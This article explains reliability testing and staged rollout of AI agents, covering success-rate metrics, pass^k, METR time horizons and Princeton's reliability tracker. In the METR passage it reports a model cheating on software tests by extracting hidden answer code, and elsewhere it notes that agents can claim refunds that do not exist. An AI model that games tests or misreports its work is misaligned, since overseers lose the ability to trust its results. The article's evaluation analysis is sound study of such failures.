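# Reliability testing and probation of AI agents before full production use

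## What is tested before an AI agent enters production

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the conversation. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, can look up an order, check the returns policy and refund a customer. In production, an agent's actions affect real customers, data or money. Before letting an agent act alone there, a company usually tests it in an artificial environment and then gives it real work with restricted authority. During this second stage, which is like an employee's probation, the company watches what the agent does and decides whether to give it more authority.

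### The parts of an agent

The shop's agent consists of a model, a scaffold, tools, permissions and an environment. The model receives the conversation so far and produces the next piece of text, which may be a reply to the customer or a request to run a tool. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the instructions (the prompt) and the memory, runs the tools and passes the results back. The tools reach the order database, the returns policy and the payment system, and the permissions limit what those tools will accept, for example by capping refunds at $100. The environment consists of the records, payment service and customers that the agent deals with.

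Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The model requests an identity check, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then requests the order record, then the returns policy. Its fourth request is for a refund, which the payment tool pays after checking that the kettle's $42 price is under the $100 cap. The model writes a confirmation and the ticket closes.

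A test score measures this whole arrangement. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and model together. It gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed errors in the tasks and the grading and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold. The model stayed the same, so the first score reflected more than the model's ability, but it is unknown how much of the increase came from the fixes and how much from the new scaffold.

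So a change to any part produces a new candidate, a version whose release the company has to decide on. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on data from more than a thousand customers of the monitoring company, warns that a new model, prompt or document-retrieval setting can shift failure rates without any obvious change in the code. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes teams whose prompts and scaffolds depended so heavily on one model's behavior that a newer model broke them. These teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

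Applied strictly, the principle would require a full round of tests after every edited sentence in the prompt. The usual solution is to automate part of the testing. *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises companies to store prompts, configurations and test cases with the code, and to run behavioural tests that block a release when scores miss a threshold. It suggests setting the threshold at the agent's current performance and tightening it as results improve, to avoid letting bad versions through or blocking harmless changes.

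*READY or Not* (2026) widens the scope of testing further. It argues that a company should qualify the agent together with the people who check it and the rules for when they check, since that combination determines how reliable the finished work is. In its results, systems that performed about equally well on their own could need quite different arrangements of human review. By this reasoning, a shop that goes from reviewing every refund to reviewing one in ten has changed the system it tested, even if the software is the same.

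### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A conventional refund program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The same input gives the same output, the programmer can list the branches, and a test that passes today will pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code or the systems it depends on.

None of this holds for the agent. A language model normally generates text by sampling from probable continuations, so the same complaint about the same kettle may lead to a refund in one run and a request for a photograph in the next. Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, and that a task that passed once can fail the next time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of reliability. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, cites earlier work in which repeated runs of multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than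 20 to 30%. That figure is second-hand and comes from reasoning problems, so it should not be used as an estimate for a refund agent.

The range of requests is also open-ended. Customers complain about two orders in one message, leave out the order number, or paste in an email that itself contains instructions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a system built for flexible use might take, and that testing multi-step behaviour costs so much more than testing single answers that most companies cannot afford reliable coverage. It concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. The argument is a sound objection to any claim to have tested everything, but it does not settle how much a company can learn from a good sample of the requests it actually gets, which is a statistical question.

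Open requests also make the right answer harder to specify. Anthropic gives the example of a test for a refund of up to $100. The test checks that the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, and that the exchange took no more than ten turns. A second model rates the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. Checking the final records is essential because an agent can announce a refund that does not exist in the database. Anthropic is more cautious about tests that prescribe the exact order of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes the designer did not expect.

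Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. If a task needs *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61%. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Real agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. An agent may recover from an error by reading the error message and trying again, or it may select the wrong order at step two and carry out every later step correctly on that order.

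Failures of the second sort are hard to detect because nothing crashes. Several of the fifteen failure modes in Vinay's taxonomy share this trait. An early instruction can drop out of a long conversation once the text exceeds the model's input limit, and the scaffold reports no error. A tool call can be valid code and still break a business rule, for example by refunding a final-sale item.

Conventional tests still work well for the parts of an agent that are conventional code, such as a check that rejects refunds above $100. AWS recommends running these tests first and behavioural evaluation after them, and warns that companies that run only the conventional tests will miss regressions. This is also a reason to enforce limits in the payment tool, where they are much easier to verify than if they are written only in the prompt.

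### The refund agent's route to full release

There is no standard sequence of tests, and companies skip, merge and reorder the stages. A cautious company might take its agent through six stages.

| Stage | Customers' requests | Data from the tools | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Invented | Simulated | None leave the test system |
| Replay | Recorded from past work | Recorded, or simulated where the record runs out | None |
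| Shadow run | Live | Live | Agent proposes; nothing happens |
| Human approval | Live | Live | Paid once an employee agrees |
| Canary release | Live, small share | Live | Paid at once |
| Full release | Live, all | Live | Paid at once |

The sandbox is an artificial environment meant to be cut off from production, but the model and scaffold in it should be the real ones. Anthropic calls it essential that the agent under test work roughly as it does in production. The customers, orders and money are made up, and a second model often plays the customer. This lets the shop stage events that are rare in a month of live work, such as a payment service that processes a payment but times out before confirming it. The shop can also run the same case a hundred times, which no later stage with live customers allows.

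Replay means running the candidate agent on recorded production work, so it faces real requests with their typos and missing details. Its weakness is that the candidate can depart from the record. For example, if the candidate asks which of two kettles arrived cracked, and the employee who handled the case never asked, the record has no answer, and the tester must stop the run or invent a reply.

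A shadow run tests the agent on current requests, orders and policies, which avoids stale data. The agent's proposed refund goes into a log while an employee or the existing system serves the customer, so the shop can compare the two decisions. Because the customer is responding to the employee or existing system rather than the agent, the shop learns less about the agent from the later turns of a long conversation than from the first.

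The approval stage is the first in which money moves. The agent prepares a refund, an employee accepts or rejects it, and the customer sees the result. Rejections are useful evidence because they show what the agent would have done alone, but only if the employee reviews each refund carefully. An employee who accepts everything leaves a record without rejections, however many mistakes the agent makes. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions in its framework for agentic AI, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works.

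In a canary release, the agent pays refunds without asking for approval on a small share of requests, and the shop keeps a quick way to return to the previous version. Each case is now fully real, but the volume is low, so a failure that occurs once in many thousands of refunds will probably go unnoticed. AWS advises companies to trigger the rollback automatically when quality falls and to rehearse it beforehand, because an untested procedure may not work in an emergency. Even a successful rollback does not recover money the agent has already paid out.

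Full release removes the last artificial condition of testing and exposes the agent to situations that the earlier stages could not include, such as customers who have heard that it pays without asking for a photograph. IMDA recommends gradual roll-out for a similar reason. Agents interact with a changing environment, and IMDA does not expect anyone to anticipate all the risks.

### What organisations do

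The study by Pan and colleagues, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is the best available account of actual practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or late pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

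Of the deployed systems in the survey, 68% ran at most ten steps before a human intervened (the paper sometimes writes "fewer than 10"), and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. Six gave their agents read-only access, so an agent for computer outages, for example, writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Three isolated the agent in a sandbox. Many teams released their agents to their own employees first, where mistakes do less harm and help is close by. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, inside a sandbox and with automated checks on the resulting code.

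Among respondents, 74% reported using people to evaluate their agents, and 52% reported using another language model. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. Some had little choice, such as a team that automates insurance approvals and learns of a mistake only when it delays a treatment or causes a financial loss, long after the agent has acted.

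The paper names reliability as the top development problem, but the evidence for this is limited. Only 29 people answered that question, and 11 of them put "Core Technical Performance" first, a category that also covers scalability, response time and computing resources. The 74% figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices. It measures how many teams use human evaluation, but doesn't by itself show that they mainly depend on it. With 31 answers, the margin of error from chance alone is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

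The sample was not random either. Pan and colleagues began with their own professional contacts and recruited survey respondents through events and online networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. They recommend reading the results as qualitative evidence and not as fixed estimates of prevalence. It is also hard to know whether restrictions on the agents helped them reach pilot or production, because the main results cover systems that got that far and there is no matched group of failed projects. The survey offers a partial comparison, in which the permitted number of steps rose when the researchers added prototypes and research systems.

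Newer figures suggest that agents have since been given more authority. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, a survey run with the investor Amplify Partners and the software company Vercel, collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Among respondents using agents, 10% gave them read-only access, 65% let them write data with a human in the loop and 25% allowed full autonomy. A year earlier, the share with write access was 52%. The survey covers permissions, not step counts, so it doesn't update the ten-step figure. The most common control was human approval of an agent's actions, at 73%. The similar 74% in the older study refers to checks on the quality of an agent's work.

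In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey, Yaron (2026) cautions that the results describe the respondents, not the industry, and that each year's sample is a different group. She also reports that the most common evaluation method is still an informal look at the output, which engineers call a "vibe review".

Formal testing before release is far from universal. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. Of the respondents, 52% ran tests on prepared cases and 37% evaluated live work. Among those with agents already in production, nearly 23% did no evaluation.

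## Why the average success rate does not settle the decision

Most tests of an agent produce an average success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating agents and argues that it hides much of what a company needs to know. A misspelt address counts the same as a deleted database in the average. The average also doesn't show whether an agent that solved a task today will solve it tomorrow, or how it would manage a task ten times as long.

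### What a failure costs

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents to correct records in its order database. An ordinary failure, such as a wrong postcode, costs $10 to fix. A severe failure, such as deleting a month of orders, costs $50,000. Agent A fails on 5% of tasks, and on average one task in 1,000 ends in a severe failure. Agent B fails on 12% of tasks, but only one task in 100,000 ends in a severe failure.

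The expected loss is the cost of each kind of failure multiplied by the number of times it is likely to happen. These are the (invented) figures for 1,000 tasks:

| | Ordinary failures | Severe failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 49 × $10 = $490 | 1 × $50,000 = $50,000 | $50,490 |
| Agent B | about 120 × $10 = $1,200 | 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 | about $1,700 |

Agent A has a higher average success rate than Agent B but costs about thirty times as much. Almost all of its expected loss comes from severe failures in one task in a thousand, so even without any ordinary failures it would lose $50,000. It would cost less than Agent B only if it failed severely in fewer than one task in about 42,000.

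Rabanser and colleagues use the same reasoning, taken from safety engineering, and define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They keep this risk score out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other measures would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

The calculation depends on the rate of severe failures, which is the hardest number to get. If Agent A's severe failures occur at random in one task per thousand, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none. Agent A would then appear to lose about $500 against Agent B's $1,200, and the shop would pick the wrong agent. Estimating the rate of such rare failures takes many more runs or another kind of evidence.

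Expected loss is also an average. Agent B still has about a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss in every 1,000 tasks. A large retailer could absorb that loss, but it might bankrupt a small shop, so the shop could sensibly pay more than $500 to avoid the risk.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task several times. Pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that it succeeds in all of them. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then for that task

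pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. For a single attempt, both are equal to the ordinary success rate.

Two agents can each average 90% on ten tasks but differ widely in pass^8. The predictable agent always solves nine of the tasks and never solves the tenth, so its pass^8 is 0.90. The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

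If the ten kinds of task are equally common, both agents fail the same number of customers. But with the predictable agent, the shop can send the tenth kind of task to an employee and let the agent handle the rest. It can't do this with the erratic agent, because any task may fail.

The erratic agent has an advantage when someone can check the result before it takes effect. Its pass@8 is nearly 1, while the predictable agent's is still 0.90. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can let the erratic agent retry until the code passes. Retrying does not work for refunds, because the money has usually been paid out before anyone discovers the mistake.

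*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k together with a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The simulated shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The benchmark's designers wrote each set of instructions so that the policy permits only one final state of the database. The agent passes this task if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can word its replies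 freely and look up records in any order. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass and still break the policy, for example by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

In the 2024 tests, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 for the shop, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. The instructions, policy and starting database were the same in each attempt, and only the conversation varied. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if GPT-4o had always solved some tasks and never the others. The actual result lies between the two, so the failures depended partly on the task and partly on chance.

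Even specialists can confuse pass@k with pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports GPT-4o's 25% as pass@8, which is impossible because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts cannot be lower than the chance of success in one.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and τ-bench has had two successors. The later one, τ³-bench, adds banking tasks and spoken conversations, according to *SEATauBench* (2026). Newer models still have the problem on similar benchmarks, though to very different degrees.

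*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% on all 20 attempts, a measure called pass^20. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second, at 47%, but only fifth on average success, at 58%. A company that chose by the average would have ranked it below less dependable models, even though most of its successes came from tasks it solved every time.

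These pass^20 figures are probably a little too high. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes by calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over tasks,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 20 runs and *k* = 20, only a perfect record counts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a "plug-in" estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes contributes 0.36 instead of zero. For the older model GPT-5.2 it gives a pass^20 of 11.75%, although the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 runs.

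Even three attempts at each task can show how inconsistent an agent is. *E-Bench* (2026) requires agents to make exact changes to a product's data and gives no partial credit. Kimi-K3, the best of the 11 models, averaged a 74% success rate. It solved 88% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 59% all three times.

### Longer tasks

The formula for errors that accumulate over the steps of a task, *p*ⁿ, also gives the longest task an agent can attempt at a required rate of success, if errors are independent and the agent never repairs one:

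| Required success rate | Longest task at 99% per step | Longest task at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 steps | 692 steps |
| 80% | 22 steps | 223 steps |
| 95% | 5 steps | 51 steps |
| 99% | 1 step | 10 steps |

The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that repair their errors. If an agent notices and fixes nine of every ten errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes a 50-step task 95% of the time instead of 61%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the nonprofit evaluator METR, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can handle mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

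Steps also differ in difficulty. If a task consists of 49 trivial steps and one hard decision, adding more trivial steps barely changes the chance of success. Some failures on long tasks are omissions, which the formula doesn't describe well. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the simulated shop and found that in 19% of them, the agent completed only part of a request with several parts. One customer wanted the address corrected on all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

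METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do a range of software tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run.

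The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as about four hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cuts the feasible task length to a quarter or less. A constant risk of error per hour would cut it to about a third, which is not very different given how rough the measurements are.

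METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80% would give about ten minutes at 99%. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows why a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that an agent can do work that has to succeed nearly every time.

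The 50% time horizons are uncertain too. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs, and METR trusted neither figure.

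The same proportional increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

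A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is predictable or erratic. *Beyond pass@1* makes this objection to METR's measure, and METR's own data partly address it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For a company, the larger problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic and stresses that very few of them penalise a single mistake, a limitation METR acknowledges. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can notice and start again, but the same mistake in the shop's database might be the $50,000 failure.

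METR has begun to address the gap with a new set of measurements, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

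Data from real work suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam calculates from the company's data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting the figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. If these estimates are roughly right, requiring 80% success instead of near-even odds shortens the tasks OpenAI's agents can handle from a few hours to about a quarter of an hour.

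An agent's success rate depends on the kind of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, so an average over both would be a poor estimate of the success rate on either kind.

### When average capability matters more

The average still matters. An agent that rejects every request is perfectly consistent but useless, and pass^k can never be higher than the average success rate. In some situations, the average should also be the basis for choosing between two candidates.

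Consistency matters less when a person checks the work. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their study, distinguishes agents that act alone from tools that help a person. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name is only a nuisance, because the programmer sees the suggestion before using it. For some tools consistency is even a drawback, as when a writing assistant produces the same story every time.

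Suppose an employee reviews every change in the database example, and a severe failure that she catches costs no more than an ordinary one. Agent A then becomes the cheaper choice only if she catches more than about 98.6% of the severe failures. That is a lot to expect of someone who sees one such failure in a thousand changes. At two minutes per change, reviewing a thousand changes would take her about 33 hours.

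The average also matters more when errors cost little or are easy to reverse. If the shop keeps good backups, restoring the deleted orders might cost $500 instead of $50,000. Agent A would then cost the shop $990 per thousand tasks, and Agent B about $1,205. Agent A is the better choice whenever a severe failure costs less than about $720. Limiting the damage can therefore sometimes change which agent the shop should prefer, even if neither agent improves. The limit has to cover the total loss, though, since a $100 cap on each refund does not prevent 500 wrong refunds.

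The shop also needs to know how often its employees make mistakes. Suppose they make an ordinary mistake in 8% of tasks and a severe one in 1 of every 20,000. Their expected loss over 1,000 tasks is about $3,300. Agent B's is $1,700, so it would be an improvement even though it fails more often than the employees. Agent A would lose the shop far more than the employees do, despite failing less often. If severe failures were equally rare for all three, Agent A would be the best choice because it has the lowest ordinary failure rate.

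This comparison requires a human error rate for the same work, which METR's horizons do not include. METR bases the length of most tasks on the attempts in which people succeeded, so a "two-hour task" is one that took successful people about two hours, regardless of how many others failed.

Rabanser and colleagues think that agents acting alone when the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this, though they admit they could be wrong. Extending the current trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but the researchers expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

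The standard is a judgment, and the essay gives no human error rate to compare it with. If employees get the same work right 99% of the time, insisting on 99.9% could keep out an agent that makes fewer mistakes than they do. A stricter standard for agents than for people may still be justified, because one model may handle every order. If it misreads a policy, it can repeat the mistake in every similar case until someone notices, whereas ten employees are less likely to misread the policy in the same way.

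Waiting for more evidence also costs money. Suppose the shop corrects 10,000 records a month. If Agent B is as good as it seems, it saves $1.60 per record compared with the employees, so another month of testing costs $16,000 in lost savings, before counting wages. But if its severe failures happen once in 1,000 tasks, a month of full use would cost about $479,000 more than keeping the employees. If the test would reveal the problem, the extra month is worthwhile as long as the shop thinks the chance of a failure rate that high is more than about 3%.

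That threshold assumes the shop would let the agent run for the whole month. If the shop stopped the agent after the first severe failure, which would come after about 1,000 tasks on average, the extra loss would be about $48,000, and the chance of a hidden problem would have to exceed 25% to justify the delay. The faster a company can detect a severe failure and stop the agent, the less testing it needs beforehand.

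## Measuring reliability with repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults

A single benchmark run tests an agent on the designers' original wording, with working tools. Testers can learn more by repeating a task, rewording the request or making a tool fail. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University combined such tests into 12 metrics and applied them to 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

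They sorted the metrics into four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, and predictability is whether its stated confidence gives warning of failure. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

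Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody can list the requests a general-purpose agent will get and the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure. These problems are smaller for the shop, because it can see from past tickets what customers ask for and can decide for itself what counts as a wrong refund. It could therefore estimate a failure rate directly and use the twelve metrics to find where the failures come from.

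### The Princeton tests

The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, calculations and work with files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and excluded the rest because earlier work had found errors in them.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then ran the tasks with five paraphrases of each request, with faults injected into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, and with altered data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and searched the transcripts for rule violations.

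All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column below shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores from the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Trajectory, mix | Which actions the agent takes | 0.77–0.90 |
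| | Trajectory, order | The order of those actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool faults | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without format changes | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with and without rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
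| | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

### Consistency

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². The overall score is the average over all tasks.

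| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 | 82% |
| 1 | (2 − 1)² = 1 | 100% |

An agent that always fails gets the same perfect consistency score as one that always succeeds. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks in one category on all three attempts, so the formula would give it a 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker gets 17% of its tasks right but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

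The score is therefore only useful alongside the success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. The agent's quality score barely changed, averaging 67 out of 100 with a standard deviation of about 1. A single run would have given nearly the right average without showing that half the cases were unstable.

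Five runs also overstate the consistency of an erratic agent. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the average score is 0.2. The study's preprint understated consistency instead, because its formula gave a task zero unless all the runs agreed. Its consistency scores are therefore too low to compare with the corrected ones.

GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, has an outcome consistency of 0.71. Corrected for the small number of runs, this means two attempts at the same task end differently about 18% of the time. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so the average doesn't describe either very well.

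Consistency partly follows from accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, and found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent. The formula for outcome consistency explains some of this, because an agent with 93% average success cannot score below 0.74, however its failures are distributed. At middling accuracy, consistency can vary much more. One agent on the Princeton tracker succeeds at 50% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.55, while another succeeds at 53% and has an outcome consistency of 0.73.

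Trajectory consistency compares the steps an agent takes across repeated runs. Suppose the shop's agent handles the cracked kettle twice. The first time, it checks the customer's identity, the order and the policy, then pays the refund. The second time, it takes the same steps but checks the policy before the order. The mix of actions is the same, so the agent scores 1 for the mix. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in a list of four, so it scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 for the sequence.

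Every agent on the tracker scored higher for the mix of steps than for their order. The lower score for order matters to the shop only if the steps need to happen in a particular sequence. Reading the policy after paying the refund would count as two substitutions, the same as reading the policy before the customer's order, but it is a much more serious change. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied steps can be useful in open-ended work and suggest not using this metric there.

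Resource consistency falls as a task's resource use varies more from run to run. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29% of the average. This variation affects budgets and response times more than whether a customer gets the right refund.

The settings may have favoured older models. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which leaves only small variations in how the hardware computes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer that control, so they ran with default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so part of their remaining inconsistency may come from random sampling.

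### Reworded requests

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original requests, capped at 1. If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.90. The paraphrases are written the way hurried users write, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

Most of the leading models handled reworded requests well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent, as in τ-bench, has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

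Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases, which are not always equivalent to the originals. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is paraphrased as a question about the population of Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. Other paraphrases could make a task harder or drop a detail. The procedure removes formatting errors and very short outputs, but the paper does not describe a human check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

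The ratio also compares only averages. An agent that starts failing five tasks when they are reworded, but passes five others it had failed, still scores 1, although its result changed on ten tasks. A shop should look at the individual tasks that changed, especially those where a small difference in phrasing led the agent to grant a refund it had refused.

Nobody seems to test systematically whether rewording a request makes an agent break rules. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found no agent safety benchmark that checks whether behaviour stays the same when someone rewords the request. The Princeton metric covers rewording, but it measures lost accuracy rather than broken rules.

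### Injected faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a test to see how the agent responds. The Princeton researchers used seven kinds of fault, and about 90% of the faults they injected were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures. A rate limit blocks requests from a program that calls a service too often. The score is again a ratio of accuracies, and eight of the 15 agents reached 1.00.

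The researchers find it surprising that agents handle technical failures better than a change of wording. However, the test may have been too easy. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The agent would see an error only if all three retries failed, which happens in

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

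of calls. On a task with ten calls, an agent would have an 81% chance of meeting no error at all. The accompanying text describes the agent as doing the retrying, so it is unclear which version the experiments used. If it was the pseudocode, scores near 1 show mainly that agents succeed when almost nothing goes wrong.

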